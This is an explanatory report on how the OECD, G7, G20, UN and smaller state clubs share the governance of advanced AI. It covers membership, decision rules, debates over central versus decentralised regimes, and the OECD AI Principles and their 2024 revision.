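# How the OECD, the G20 and smaller clubs of states share the governance of advanced AI

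## The institutions, their members and their powers

No single international body governs advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time and the systems that people build on them. Governments divide the work among the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), two groups of large economies called the G7 and the G20, the United Nations (UN), and a number of smaller arrangements among selected states. These bodies differ in their membership, how they make decisions, whether they employ staff to carry out those decisions, and whether the decisions legally bind governments.

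AI raises international questions partly because its effects cross borders. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of autonomous weapons. A state with lighter regulation may gain an edge over its rivals, which then have a reason to relax their own rules, and all of them may end up worse off than under a common rule. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can also operate in many jurisdictions at once, so one national regulator reaches only part of what they do. A handful of countries develop the advanced systems and chips, but they cannot easily keep access to many of the models within their borders, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Most governments therefore have to deal with systems that they had no chance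 to regulate during development.

International organisations took up AI governance early. They account for 166 initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 from national authorities, in a Council of Europe inventory used by Tallberg and colleagues. Each initiative counts equally, whether it is a page of principles or a draft treaty, so the figures measure activity rather than effect.

### The OECD

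The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 countries, most of them wealthy market economies. Twenty governments signed its founding treaty in December 1960. The OECD's governing body is the Council, in which each member country and the European Union (EU) have a representative.

The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) sets out how the organisation takes decisions. Each member has one vote, and the Council normally acts by mutual agreement of all members. If a member abstains, the text still passes but does not apply to that member. A government that dislikes a proposal on AI can therefore object, which stops the text for all 38 members, or abstain and let the other 37 go ahead. The option to abstain makes agreement easier to reach than it would be under a plain unanimity rule.

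The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. It can also adopt Recommendations, which have mattered more for AI. These are non-binding legal instruments, open to members and to other states that choose to adhere. The OECD describes them as political commitments that adherents are expected to do their best to implement. The OECD AI Principles of 2019 are a Recommendation, so no court can enforce them, and a government that neglects them risks little more than questions from its peers.

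The OECD Secretariat employs more than 3,500 people, and more than 300 committees and other expert bodies develop standards and review policies, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure*. The treaty bars the staff from taking instructions from any government, but the Council appoints the Secretary-General to five-year terms and approves the staffing plans and the annual budget. A permanent staff allows the OECD to take on work that continues between meetings, such as running the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire through which organisations report publicly on their AI practices.

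Joining the OECD takes years. The Council adopts a roadmap for each candidate, and OECD committees then examine whether the candidate's laws and policies meet OECD standards. The Council must approve admission unanimously, so one member can ordinarily keep a candidate out. According to A24's *Por Malvinas* (October 2026), the United Kingdom could use such a veto against Argentina in their dispute over the Falkland Islands.

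By mid-November 2026, no candidate had completed accession that year, and the OECD still had 38 members. Romania had come closest. Its prime minister, Luca Niculescu, announced on 16 November that the country had 24 of the 25 formal opinions it needed, according to Antena 3's *România este foarte aproape de aderarea la OCDE, anunță premierul Luca Niculescu*. Earlier that month, he said in Mediafax's *Luca Niculescu explică avantajele aderării României la OCDE* that there were eight candidates and that he expected Romania to join within months.

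### The G7 and the G20

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty and no secretariat. Each year one member holds the presidency, sets the agenda, and has its officials run the meetings and draft the statements. Members agree the statements by consensus, and these have political weight but are not legally binding. The G7's best-known text on AI is the Hiroshima Code, a voluntary 2023 code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

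The G20 has a far wider membership: 19 countries, the EU, and the African Union, which took its seat in September 2023. Together they account for 85 per cent of the world's GDP, 75 per cent of its trade and two-thirds of its people, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Their leaders have met at least once a year since the 2008 financial crisis. The G20 also decides by consensus and issues declarations that are not legally binding.

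In practice the consensus can be incomplete. When the finance ministers issued a statement at Asheville, North Carolina, in 2026, China withheld its support from four paragraphs, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat*. Relations between members can also be strained. The American hosts dropped the customary group photograph at the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta in October because European representatives objected to posing with Russia's foreign minister, according to *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (Sunny K S, 2026).

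The G20 has no charter and no staff, so it depends heavily on whichever country holds the chair. South Africa held about 130 official meetings during its 2025 presidency, 25 of them for ministers, while the American calendar for 2026 has five ministerial meetings, according to Mereja. The guest list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, which is not a member, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The White House also did not invite the heads of international organisations, who include the Secretary-General of the OECD, on the ground that these organisations are not G20 members, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026).

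A G20 host can withhold an invitation without ending a country's membership. South Africa maintains that it is still a full member, and Germany's chancellor has publicly agreed. The changes may not last, because the United Kingdom takes the chair in 2027 and has privately indicated that it will again invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

### The United Nations

The UN has 193 member states, nearly all the states in the world. Each has one vote in the General Assembly. Ordinary resolutions need a majority and important ones need a two-thirds majority, though the Assembly adopts many without a vote. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the budget.

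The UN Security Council has 15 members, and its decisions bind every UN member. A decision needs nine votes, and on substantive matters China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. The Council could therefore impose binding rules on advanced AI, but only if neither the United States nor China vetoed them.

A permanent Secretariat under the Secretary-General serves both bodies. Specialised agencies have their own members, budgets and staff. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 with the support of all 193 of its members at the time. The United States, where the leading developers are based, was not then a member. It rejoined in July 2023 but had still not adopted the Recommendation some months later, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

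### Terms for shared governance

Political scientists use the word "regime" for the rules, expectations and procedures that states accept on one subject. The regime for world trade is centred on the World Trade Organization. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject without any of them having authority over the others. Governance by such a complex, rather than by one central organisation, is called a decentralised regime. Climate change is the usual example of a regime complex. States negotiate treaties under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a separate panel assesses the science, the Green Climate Fund and the World Bank finance projects, and a coalition of cities runs its own programmes. Tallberg and colleagues described AI governance as a regime complex in 2023, and the description still fits.

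Soft law consists of written commitments that states accept without taking on a legal duty. The OECD AI Principles are soft law. The EU's AI Act is hard law, because companies that break it face fines. Soft law can become hard law if governments later write it into a statute or treaty.

A club is an arrangement among selected states that gives members a benefit it can deny to others, or that admits only states meeting its conditions. By the test of conditions the OECD is itself a club, and a demanding one. The smaller clubs that deal with AI have different purposes, and the purpose largely settles how much it costs a state to stay outside:

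- Some clubs set norms, as the G7 did with the Hiroshima Code. Outsiders lose their say in the drafting, but they can read and copy the published text.
- Others test models. The international network of government AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, brings evaluators together to compare methods. Members gain expertise and findings that they can keep among themselves.
- Others again control supplies. Pax Silica, the US-led club on AI supply chains launched in December 2025, is the main case. Here outsiders may lose access to physical goods, so exclusion can hurt most.

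Forum shopping means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give the answer one wants. In the 1980s the United States and other industrial countries could not get stricter rules on patents and copyright in the World Intellectual Property Organization. They took the matter to the world trade talks, where they could offer market access in return, and won a binding agreement in 1994. A regime complex encourages forum shopping because it gives states several institutions to choose from. The Carnegie Endowment warns that rivals such as the United States and China are especially prone to it, and to setting up competing bodies when no existing one suits them.

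### Who belongs to both the OECD and the G20

The table sorts the G20's 19 member countries by their standing at the OECD. It includes South Africa, for the reason given above, and leaves out Poland.

| Standing at the OECD | G20 countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Member, and also in the G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| Member, not in the G7 | Australia, Korea, Mexico, Türkiye | 4 |
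| Not a member, accession under way | Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia | 3 |
| Not a member, no accession under way | China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 5 |
| Total | | 19 |

Eleven of the G20's 19 member countries belong to the OECD and eight do not. Of the OECD's 38 members, 27 have no national seat in the G20, although many of them are represented there through the EU. Romania is not a G20 country, so its entry into the OECD would leave the count at eleven. Indonesia's entry would raise it to twelve, but its government aims to join in 2028, according to *Prabowo Terima Sekjen OECD, Targetkan Indonesia Jadi Anggota Pertama dari ASEAN*. Even if Argentina, Brazil and Indonesia all joined, five G20 countries, including China, would remain outside the OECD.

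China is one of the few places where companies develop advanced AI, but it is not an OECD member. It is one of five "Key Partners", with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. These countries join policy discussions and appear in the statistics, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. Key Partners have no vote in the Council, so the Chinese government cannot vote on the AI texts that the OECD adopts and follows up.

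Chinese, Indian and American ministers all sit in the G20, so a text it adopts starts with broader support than the OECD can provide. But unlike the OECD, the G20 has no staff of its own to draft the text, collect data or check a year later whether anything has been done. Officials from the host country do what they can, then hand the work over to the next host.

The two bodies can make up for each other's weakness, as they did in 2019. The OECD wrote its AI Principles, and a month later the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them, which brought in China and Russia. This arrangement depends on the goodwill of the G20's host, who decides how much help to accept from international staff. The American decision on invitations is a warning, but a limited one, because it concerns the leaders' summit. The heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank still attended the finance ministers'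 meeting at Asheville, The National reported.

### Milestones, 2019 to December 2026

- May 2019: The OECD Council adopts the AI Principles as a Recommendation.
- June 2019: The G20 endorses AI principles drawn from the OECD's.
- June 2020: Fifteen founding members launch the Global Partnership on AI.
- November 2021: UNESCO adopts its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- September 2023: The African Union takes its seat in the G20.
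- October 2023: China's president, Xi Jinping, announces a Global AI Governance Initiative.
- October 2023: The G7 publishes the Hiroshima Code.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- December 2023: The UN's advisory body on AI publishes its interim report.
- May 2024: The OECD revises its AI Principles.
- July 2024: The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD combine their work on AI.
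- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature.
- November 2024: The international network of AI safety institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- February 2025: The OECD launches the Hiroshima reporting framework.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica.
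- 2 September 2026: G20 ministers agree the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text on emerging technologies.
- 14–15 December 2026: G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami.

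## Choosing between one central body and many

Governments that want international rules for advanced AI first have to decide whether to give the work to one organisation or to several. In spring 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a single authority for the most capable systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single institution had faded within a year, and many people expected a set of overlapping bodies instead.

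Centralisation is a matter of degree. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines it as the extent to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. World trade is highly centralised because most of it comes under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of separate agreements. States can also centralise the governance of one part of AI, such as military uses or computing hardware, and leave the rest as it is.

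### The jobs to be shared out

Whether one organisation could govern advanced AI depends on which functions that involves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight. Four concern research and the spread of technology, and four concern making and enforcing rules. The table gives them in that order, with the international efforts that existed in 2023.

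| Function | What it involves | International efforts in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Finding ways to prevent misuse and accidents | British and American proposals, both exploratory |
| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Agreeing what AI can do and how to limit the harm | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, International Telecommunication Union |
| Frontier development | Building cutting-edge systems together | None under way |
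| Access | Sharing those systems, with the training and infrastructure to use them | None identified |
| Safety norms and standards | Setting guidelines for development, use and regulation | The standards bodies ISO and IEC; lawmaking in Europe |
| Help with implementation | Assisting those who adopt the standards | Little |
| Compliance monitoring | Auditing, certifying or licensing | Little |
| Control of inputs | Managing chips, data and models | American, Japanese and Dutch controls on chip-related exports to China |

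International bodies were most active in work that involved only discussion and writing, and did little that required checking on companies or governments. The Hiroshima reporting framework and the network of AI safety institutes, which came later, narrow this gap somewhat, but both depend on voluntary cooperation.

Ho and colleagues sort the functions into four possible institutions: a commission to assess the science, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access, and a joint safety research project. Each has its own difficulty. For example, the commission could become politicised, and the research project might not get access to companies' models. Some of the functions also conflict, because sharing powerful systems widely would spread a technology that controls on inputs are meant to contain. One organisation can take on both tasks, as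 the IAEA does when it promotes nuclear energy and guards against its military use, but it then has to resolve the conflict internally.

The Institute for Law and AI's review of the literature covers more ground. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, examined 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
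- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint international research
- distributing benefits or access.

The eight functions listed by Ho and colleagues do not include emergency response. A designer who worked from their list alone could assign every function and still leave nobody responsible for responding to a serious incident.

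Maas and Villalobos also point out that founding an institution is only one option. A large jurisdiction can regulate at home and let its rules influence companies elsewhere. States can also apply existing international law to AI or adapt organisations they already have. States have recently tended to choose these easier options, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. People who propose copying bodies founded decades ago often underestimate this change.

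### Six considerations from earlier regimes

Cihon and colleagues examine the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to see what benefits and drawbacks centralisation has brought, and they discuss six considerations.

Political power is one argument for a central body. The WTO's rule that a member must treat all other members equally has become the foundation of international trade. The WTO also influences environmental treaties, whose negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable authority, and its treaties have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the replacement of the chemicals it restricted with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct the mistake, in the Kigali Amendment. However, a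 central body's power is only a benefit if it is used well, and anyone who thinks environmental treaties should restrict trade will see the WTO's influence on them as a drawback.

Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. Hundreds of environmental agreements, some overlapping, have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion. Governments pay for travel to separate meetings and report to separate bodies, while secretariats duplicate each other's work. Poorer states and civil society groups are hit hardest because they cannot send people to every meeting. In AI, each organisation also has to hire from the same small pool of machine learning specialists.

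One argument against a central body is that it can be slow and brittle. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. Trade is therefore the best example both of a central body's power and of how long it takes to get everyone to agree. Cihon and colleagues also expect AI negotiations to be slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and because companies know more than governments do.

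They use "brittleness" to mean that a central institution, once founded, may fail to adapt or may fall under the influence of those it oversees. They cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming itself in the 1990s. Lobbying is easier when there is only one institution to win over. Spreading the work across several institutions only partly protects against this, since the richest companies and states can afford to send representatives to every forum.

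An agreement rarely attracts many states while also demanding a great deal of them, which is another argument for decentralisation. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change weakened its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. A smaller arrangement, the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, got non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Similarly, states that would refuse a comprehensive AI treaty might accept a separate agreement on, for example, testing standards for autonomous weapons.

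Forum shopping can help or hurt. The United States led the move of patent rules into trade talks over the protests of developing countries, and most other successful examples have also been American. Weaker parties can use the tactic too. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN process for a new forum and won the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. A central body would make such moves harder, which is a drawback when the established forum is stalled.

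Policy coordination also gives no clear reason to prefer one central body or many. A central body can prevent conflicting mandates, as the WTO has done in trade. Separate bodies can also align their policies on their own. Several organisations have tried to reduce greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often because the parties to the UN climate convention asked them to. The WTO itself grew out of an earlier general agreement and many regional and sectoral treaties, but this took decades, and for many of those years governments chose whichever forum suited them or did nothing.

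### Why the answer depends on design

Cihon and colleagues find two considerations on each side and two that could go either way, so they don't favour either option outright. They conclude that a powerful, adaptable institution with a manageable mandate would improve on the present patchwork, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A central body that fails discredits later attempts. One that survives without achieving much may be worse, because it takes the place a better institution could have filled.

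They suggest that governments can reduce the danger by renegotiating the mandate at fixed intervals, adding new subjects one module at a time, writing broad principles instead of detailed rules, and including sunset clauses, under which a provision lapses unless states renew it. But nobody designs an international institution alone. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. They eventually led to the Global Partnership on AI, a looser body than the scientific panel its sponsors had first intended.

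The historical cases are also few, and trade and the environment differ in more than how centralised their governance is. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the big economic institutions had American support from the start and may simply have given American power an institutional form. If so, a central AI body modelled on the WTO would have little of its influence without that support. They also acknowledge that centralisation may address the wrong problem, because the real obstacle could be geopolitical.

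Their analysis treats centralisation in general terms, but the weight of each of the six considerations depends on the task. Duplication does the most harm where experts are scarce, as in model testing, so there is a good case for pooling that work. Slowness matters more for technical rules, which go out of date quickly, than for a periodic scientific assessment. The tension between breadth and depth is sharpest in compliance monitoring, because inspectors need powers that many states will refuse to grant. One structure is therefore unlikely to suit all of these tasks.

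### Two kinds of cooperation problem

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) take a firmer position, preferring to strengthen existing bodies. They start from what prevents states from cooperating at all.

First-order cooperation problems arise because no government stands above states. Each state must guess the others' intentions, and none can be sure that anyone will enforce an agreement. AI makes this worse because a technical breakthrough can strengthen both a country's economy and its military. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's progress. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that such controls damaged the prospects for cooperation.

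Second-order cooperation problems are problems with the institutions that are meant to make cooperation easier. Decolonisation brought many more states into international negotiations, and closer economic ties brought harder subjects, but the organisations founded after 1945 changed little. Governments responded by creating new organisations, whose mandates often overlap with those of the old ones. At least four bodies now work on technical standards for AI, and a company can choose the one that suits it.

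Roberts and colleagues argue against an IAEA for AI because of these problems. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. By then, governments agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human survival, but they have no such agreement on AI. An AI agency would also need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work, and those companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture the agency.

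Their claim that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology is less convincing. American export controls work, to the extent that they do, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that is right, controlling chips would slow the first developers of a dangerous capability but do less and less to stop those who follow. A monitoring agency might therefore be able to rely on tracking chips, but only for a limited time.

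Roberts and colleagues describe the existing institutions as a weak regime complex, in which the institutions have some links but do much of their work in isolation. Governments could strengthen it by aligning targets, sharing information, forming partnerships between institutions and agreeing how to settle conflicts. They see its main advantage as letting work continue in one forum while politics blocks another. On legitimacy, they say a UN agency would have a clearer mandate from the world's governments, whereas a regime complex gives companies, cities and civil society more ways to take part, if those groups can afford to attend.

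One proposal is to use the OECD as a stopgap source of expert guidance. Some states may ignore its work because most of its members are European, so the G20 would delegate specific projects to the OECD, as it has done with parts of international tax policy. This would extend the OECD-G20 pairing that produced the 2019 AI principles, and would depend just as much on the goodwill of whichever country chairs the G20.

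The argument has a gap, because mistrust between the United States and China hampers existing bodies as well as new ones, and better links among existing bodies do not remove that mistrust. Roberts and colleagues establish that a decentralised regime is easier to start and harder to block entirely, but not that it can go far enough.

### The climate comparison

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick reach a similar conclusion by starting from the jobs that AI governance has to do. They reduce these to four: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting collective security. They give three reasons to divide the work. Several jobs have to move forward at the same time. They also need different participants, since some require nearly every state and others require only a few capable ones, or companies alongside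 governments. And a regime complex can begin with non-binding agreements, without waiting for a treaty.

Klein and Patrick also see two drawbacks. With nobody in charge, the bodies may duplicate some tasks and neglect others, and governments become harder to hold to account. Dissatisfied states can also turn to whichever forum suits them or set up rival bodies. To limit these problems, Klein and Patrick would have governments agree on shared principles from the beginning.

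Their main precedent is climate change. The climate regime includes UN treaties, a scientific panel, funds, city networks, the International Energy Agency, groups of large economies and coalitions of financial firms. Roberts and colleagues use the same example and describe how the regime developed. Governments spent decades seeking a single comprehensive agreement, but the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce one. Attention then shifted to action by many governments, local authorities and companies, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplying the science.

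The climate example shows that many bodies can keep working on a problem without one directing the rest. It is weaker evidence that they will solve it. Roberts and colleagues concede that governments and companies have gone back on climate pledges. Maas and Villalobos report that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the scientific panel on climate, and AI has nothing similar to build on. Companies also hold much of the important information about AI and can refuse to share it with researchers.

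Klein and Patrick treat cyberspace as a warning for AI governance, and in some respects it is a closer match than climate. The United States has favoured light regulation of the internet, the EU has stressed individual rights, and China has insisted on state control. The disagreement left governance badly fragmented and turned elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union into contests between blocs. Klein and Patrick see similar divisions in how the three regulate AI at home. AI governance might come to resemble climate governance if the large powers tolerate each other's forums, which they did not do in cyberspace.

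### Whether coordination can reach the most dangerous capabilities

A regime complex helps states that already share some goals. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contends that states do not share goals for the most dangerous capabilities. The paper divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outperform people across many kinds of task, by who builds it and for what purpose. Low AGI covers commercial products that companies sell to the public under outside scrutiny, while high AGI covers systems that states develop in secret for defence and intelligence.

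Max accepts that "regime complex" is a fair description for commercial systems, where standards bodies, regulators and companies overlap but share a basic commitment to transparency and accountability. State systems, Max argues, lack the preconditions for any regime: common norms, openness about capabilities and intentions, and a way to verify what others are doing. NATO's military AI programmes and China's are opposed efforts, and liaison between institutions will not make them a common project. Max sees this failure as structural, so better institutional design cannot repair it.

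The argument is theoretical and relies heavily on an analogy with relations between the EU and Russia. Max cites a 2020 study which found that energy trade and academic exchange continued through years of political crisis, and infers that AI cooperation could likewise survive strategic rivalry. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended much of that trade and exchange. This weakens the reassuring half of the argument more than the worrying half, because it suggests that a security crisis may end commercial cooperation too. Max does describe how governments can pull commercial technology into the security sphere, mainly using the example of the American chip controls of October 2022.

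Even so, the objection does not favour a central body, because an international inspectorate would need common norms, openness and verification at least as much as a network would. It would also need them earlier, since states would have to grant it powers at the outset. Without them, neither design would work for secret military programmes. A government that wants to limit such programmes has to rely on direct bargaining between the powers concerned, and neither the OECD nor the G20 is a plausible substitute for that.

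The objection is also narrower than it first appears. Frontier developers are companies, and Max notes that state programmes adapt methods from commercial and open research, so many dangerous capabilities will appear first in systems that regulators and outside testers can reach. Max recommends that international bodies concentrate on those systems through technical standards, transparency and graduated forms of verification, which are a considerable part of what a decentralised regime is for.

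Work can also start before the preconditions are in place. The IAEA existed for eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to research that Maas and Villalobos cite, technical experts from the United States and China readily work together in standards organisations, but their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but think the great powers may share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. These are reasons to try, but they fall well short of showing that verification will follow. The superpowers that built the nuclear regime agreed on what they feared, whereas there is less agreement about the dangers of AI.

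### Measuring the regime complex

Much of this debate took place before anyone had counted the institutions. Cihon and colleagues called for regular monitoring of whether AI bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps. Researchers have since begun to gather the data. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* sets out to track the scale, diversity, density and hierarchy of the regime complex between 2015 and 2024. A larger study in 2025 by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) report in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that the study found no hierarchy among the institutions, a concentration in Europe, and only weak differentiation by function.

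Weak differentiation is awkward for defenders of decentralisation. Klein and Patrick's case assumes that separate bodies take on separate jobs. If many of them do much the same thing, states maintain numerous institutions without getting the benefit of specialisation. The finding does not show that a central body would do better, but it suggests that the useful question is now which bodies should give up which tasks.

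Recent policy work has moved further towards accepting many bodies. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) calls consolidation premature and the current diversity beneficial. Its sequel, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, traces how one governance document builds on another and argues that the system can stay coherent if the documents connect, even if they never converge. For instance, the Hiroshima reporting framework can be linked to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. Such links between texts are useful, but they do not show whether companies or governments behave more consistently as a result.

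Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School found that regional forums were adapting shared safety aims to local needs (*Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition*, 2025). This suggests that some fragmentation reflects real differences in what countries need. The forums' members account for 62 per cent of the world economy, though that figure doesn't measure how much governing the forums do.

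Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, measured a different kind of division. They coded 15 instruments and institutions by who may join and by what each one emphasises, with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each theme. Their index of orientation is:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scores −2, the lowest possible value, the G7's Hiroshima process −1.5 and the OECD AI Principles −1. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies both score +2, at the other end of the scale. Bodies that admit only states with shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to every state put more weight on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming around WAICO.

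The index adds three themes and subtracts two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1 instead of zero. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI scores exactly +1, which may partly reflect this imbalance. The researchers have not yet tested whether independent coders would assign the same scores. Still, the gap between the two ends of the scale is wide enough that some recoding would not close it. The gap matters for the hope that separate bodies will gradually organise themselves as trade agreements once did, because those agreements differed in detail but shared a purpose. As of June 2026, the rival body, WAICO, was still largely a plan. It had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no settled budget or voting rules.

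## Writing common principles at the OECD

The OECD's AI Principles of May 2019 were the first standard on AI that governments had agreed among themselves. The OECD had maintained this common text for seven years while China's proposed organisation, WAICO, was still working out its budget and voting rules. Writing such a text is one of the easier jobs in a decentralised regime, and the OECD does it well, but it is harder to find out whether anyone acts on it.

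### From expert group to Council

The OECD began working on AI in 2016. In May 2018 its Digital Policy Committee, which brings together officials from member governments, agreed to form a group of experts. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities took part. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The committee drafted a Recommendation from the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting in mid-March. Ministers adopted it in the Council on 22 May 2019.

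The process took about a year, which is fast for a text that 36 governments had to accept. The procedure probably helped in two ways. The experts could work out what the principles should cover without committing any government, which gave officials a starting point. And no parliament had to ratify the text, because a Recommendation is not binding.

The non-members Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania adhered to the principles at the start, bringing the total to 42 countries, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica later became members, and Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had adhered by the end of 2023. A non-member that adheres makes the same political commitment as a member but cannot vote in the Council on revisions to the text.

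The OECD Recommendation on AI probably now has 48 adherents. The OECD (2024) announced 47 in May 2024, by then including the EU, and its website still gave that figure in August 2026. But Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025. According to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025), it was one of ten adherents from outside the OECD's membership, which together with the 38 members make 48.

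### The principles and the 2024 revision

Half of the Recommendation sets out five principles for AI actors, meaning everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. The Council revised these principles in May 2024.

| Principle | What AI actors should do | New in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Pursue benefits for people and the planet, such as less inequality | An explicit mention of environmental sustainability |
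| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Respect these throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight | Privacy in the heading; misinformation; misuse and uses outside the intended purpose |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the output | A fuller list of what to disclose, including capabilities and limitations |
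| Robustness, security and safety | Make sure that systems work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions | Ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm; protection of reliable information |
| Accountability | Answer for how systems work, keep records of data and decisions, and manage risks at every stage | Cooperation with suppliers and users; intellectual property and labour rights |

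The other half consists of five recommendations to governments:

- invest in AI research, and encourage open science and open-source tools
- build up the data, computing power and networks that AI needs, and make them widely accessible
- adopt policies that help trustworthy systems move from research into use, for example by allowing trials in controlled settings, and work with other jurisdictions to keep rules compatible
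- train people to work with AI and support workers who lose their jobs to it
- cooperate internationally on sharing knowledge, technical standards and comparable statistics.

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, prompted much of the revision. In a report to the Council, the OECD (2024) explained that the new wording on misinformation responds to fears about the effect of convincing synthetic content on elections and public debate. Worries about intellectual property had also grown sharply. The part of the text most directly relevant to advanced AI is the passage on overriding or shutting down systems. It responds to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

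The Council also moved the provisions on keeping records and managing risks out of the robustness principle, where they had been since 2019, because later work on accountability had made it clear that they apply to every principle. It changed "bias" to "harmful bias", since not all bias leads to unfair treatment.

The principles remain very general. Three of the five qualify their requirements with some version of the phrase "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". This lets one text cover both a hospital's diagnostic software and a public chatbot, and lets governments with very different laws accept it. It also means an outsider could rarely show that a company had broken a principle.

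### Monitoring what adherents do

Twice a year the OECD invites officials in each participating jurisdiction to report new AI policies through a structured survey. Their answers go into the database of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a website launched in February 2020 that also carries statistics on AI research, investment and jobs. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 reported by adherents and the EU. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017. By 2026 the database covered more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to one of its entries, the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026).

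These figures are useful for learning what other governments have tried, but they are weak evidence that the principles work. Governments report on themselves, and many might have written AI strategies without the principles. The 2024 report finds "progress" on all five principles for AI actors, but it has no common standard that a country could fail to meet, and some adherents asked for benchmarks.

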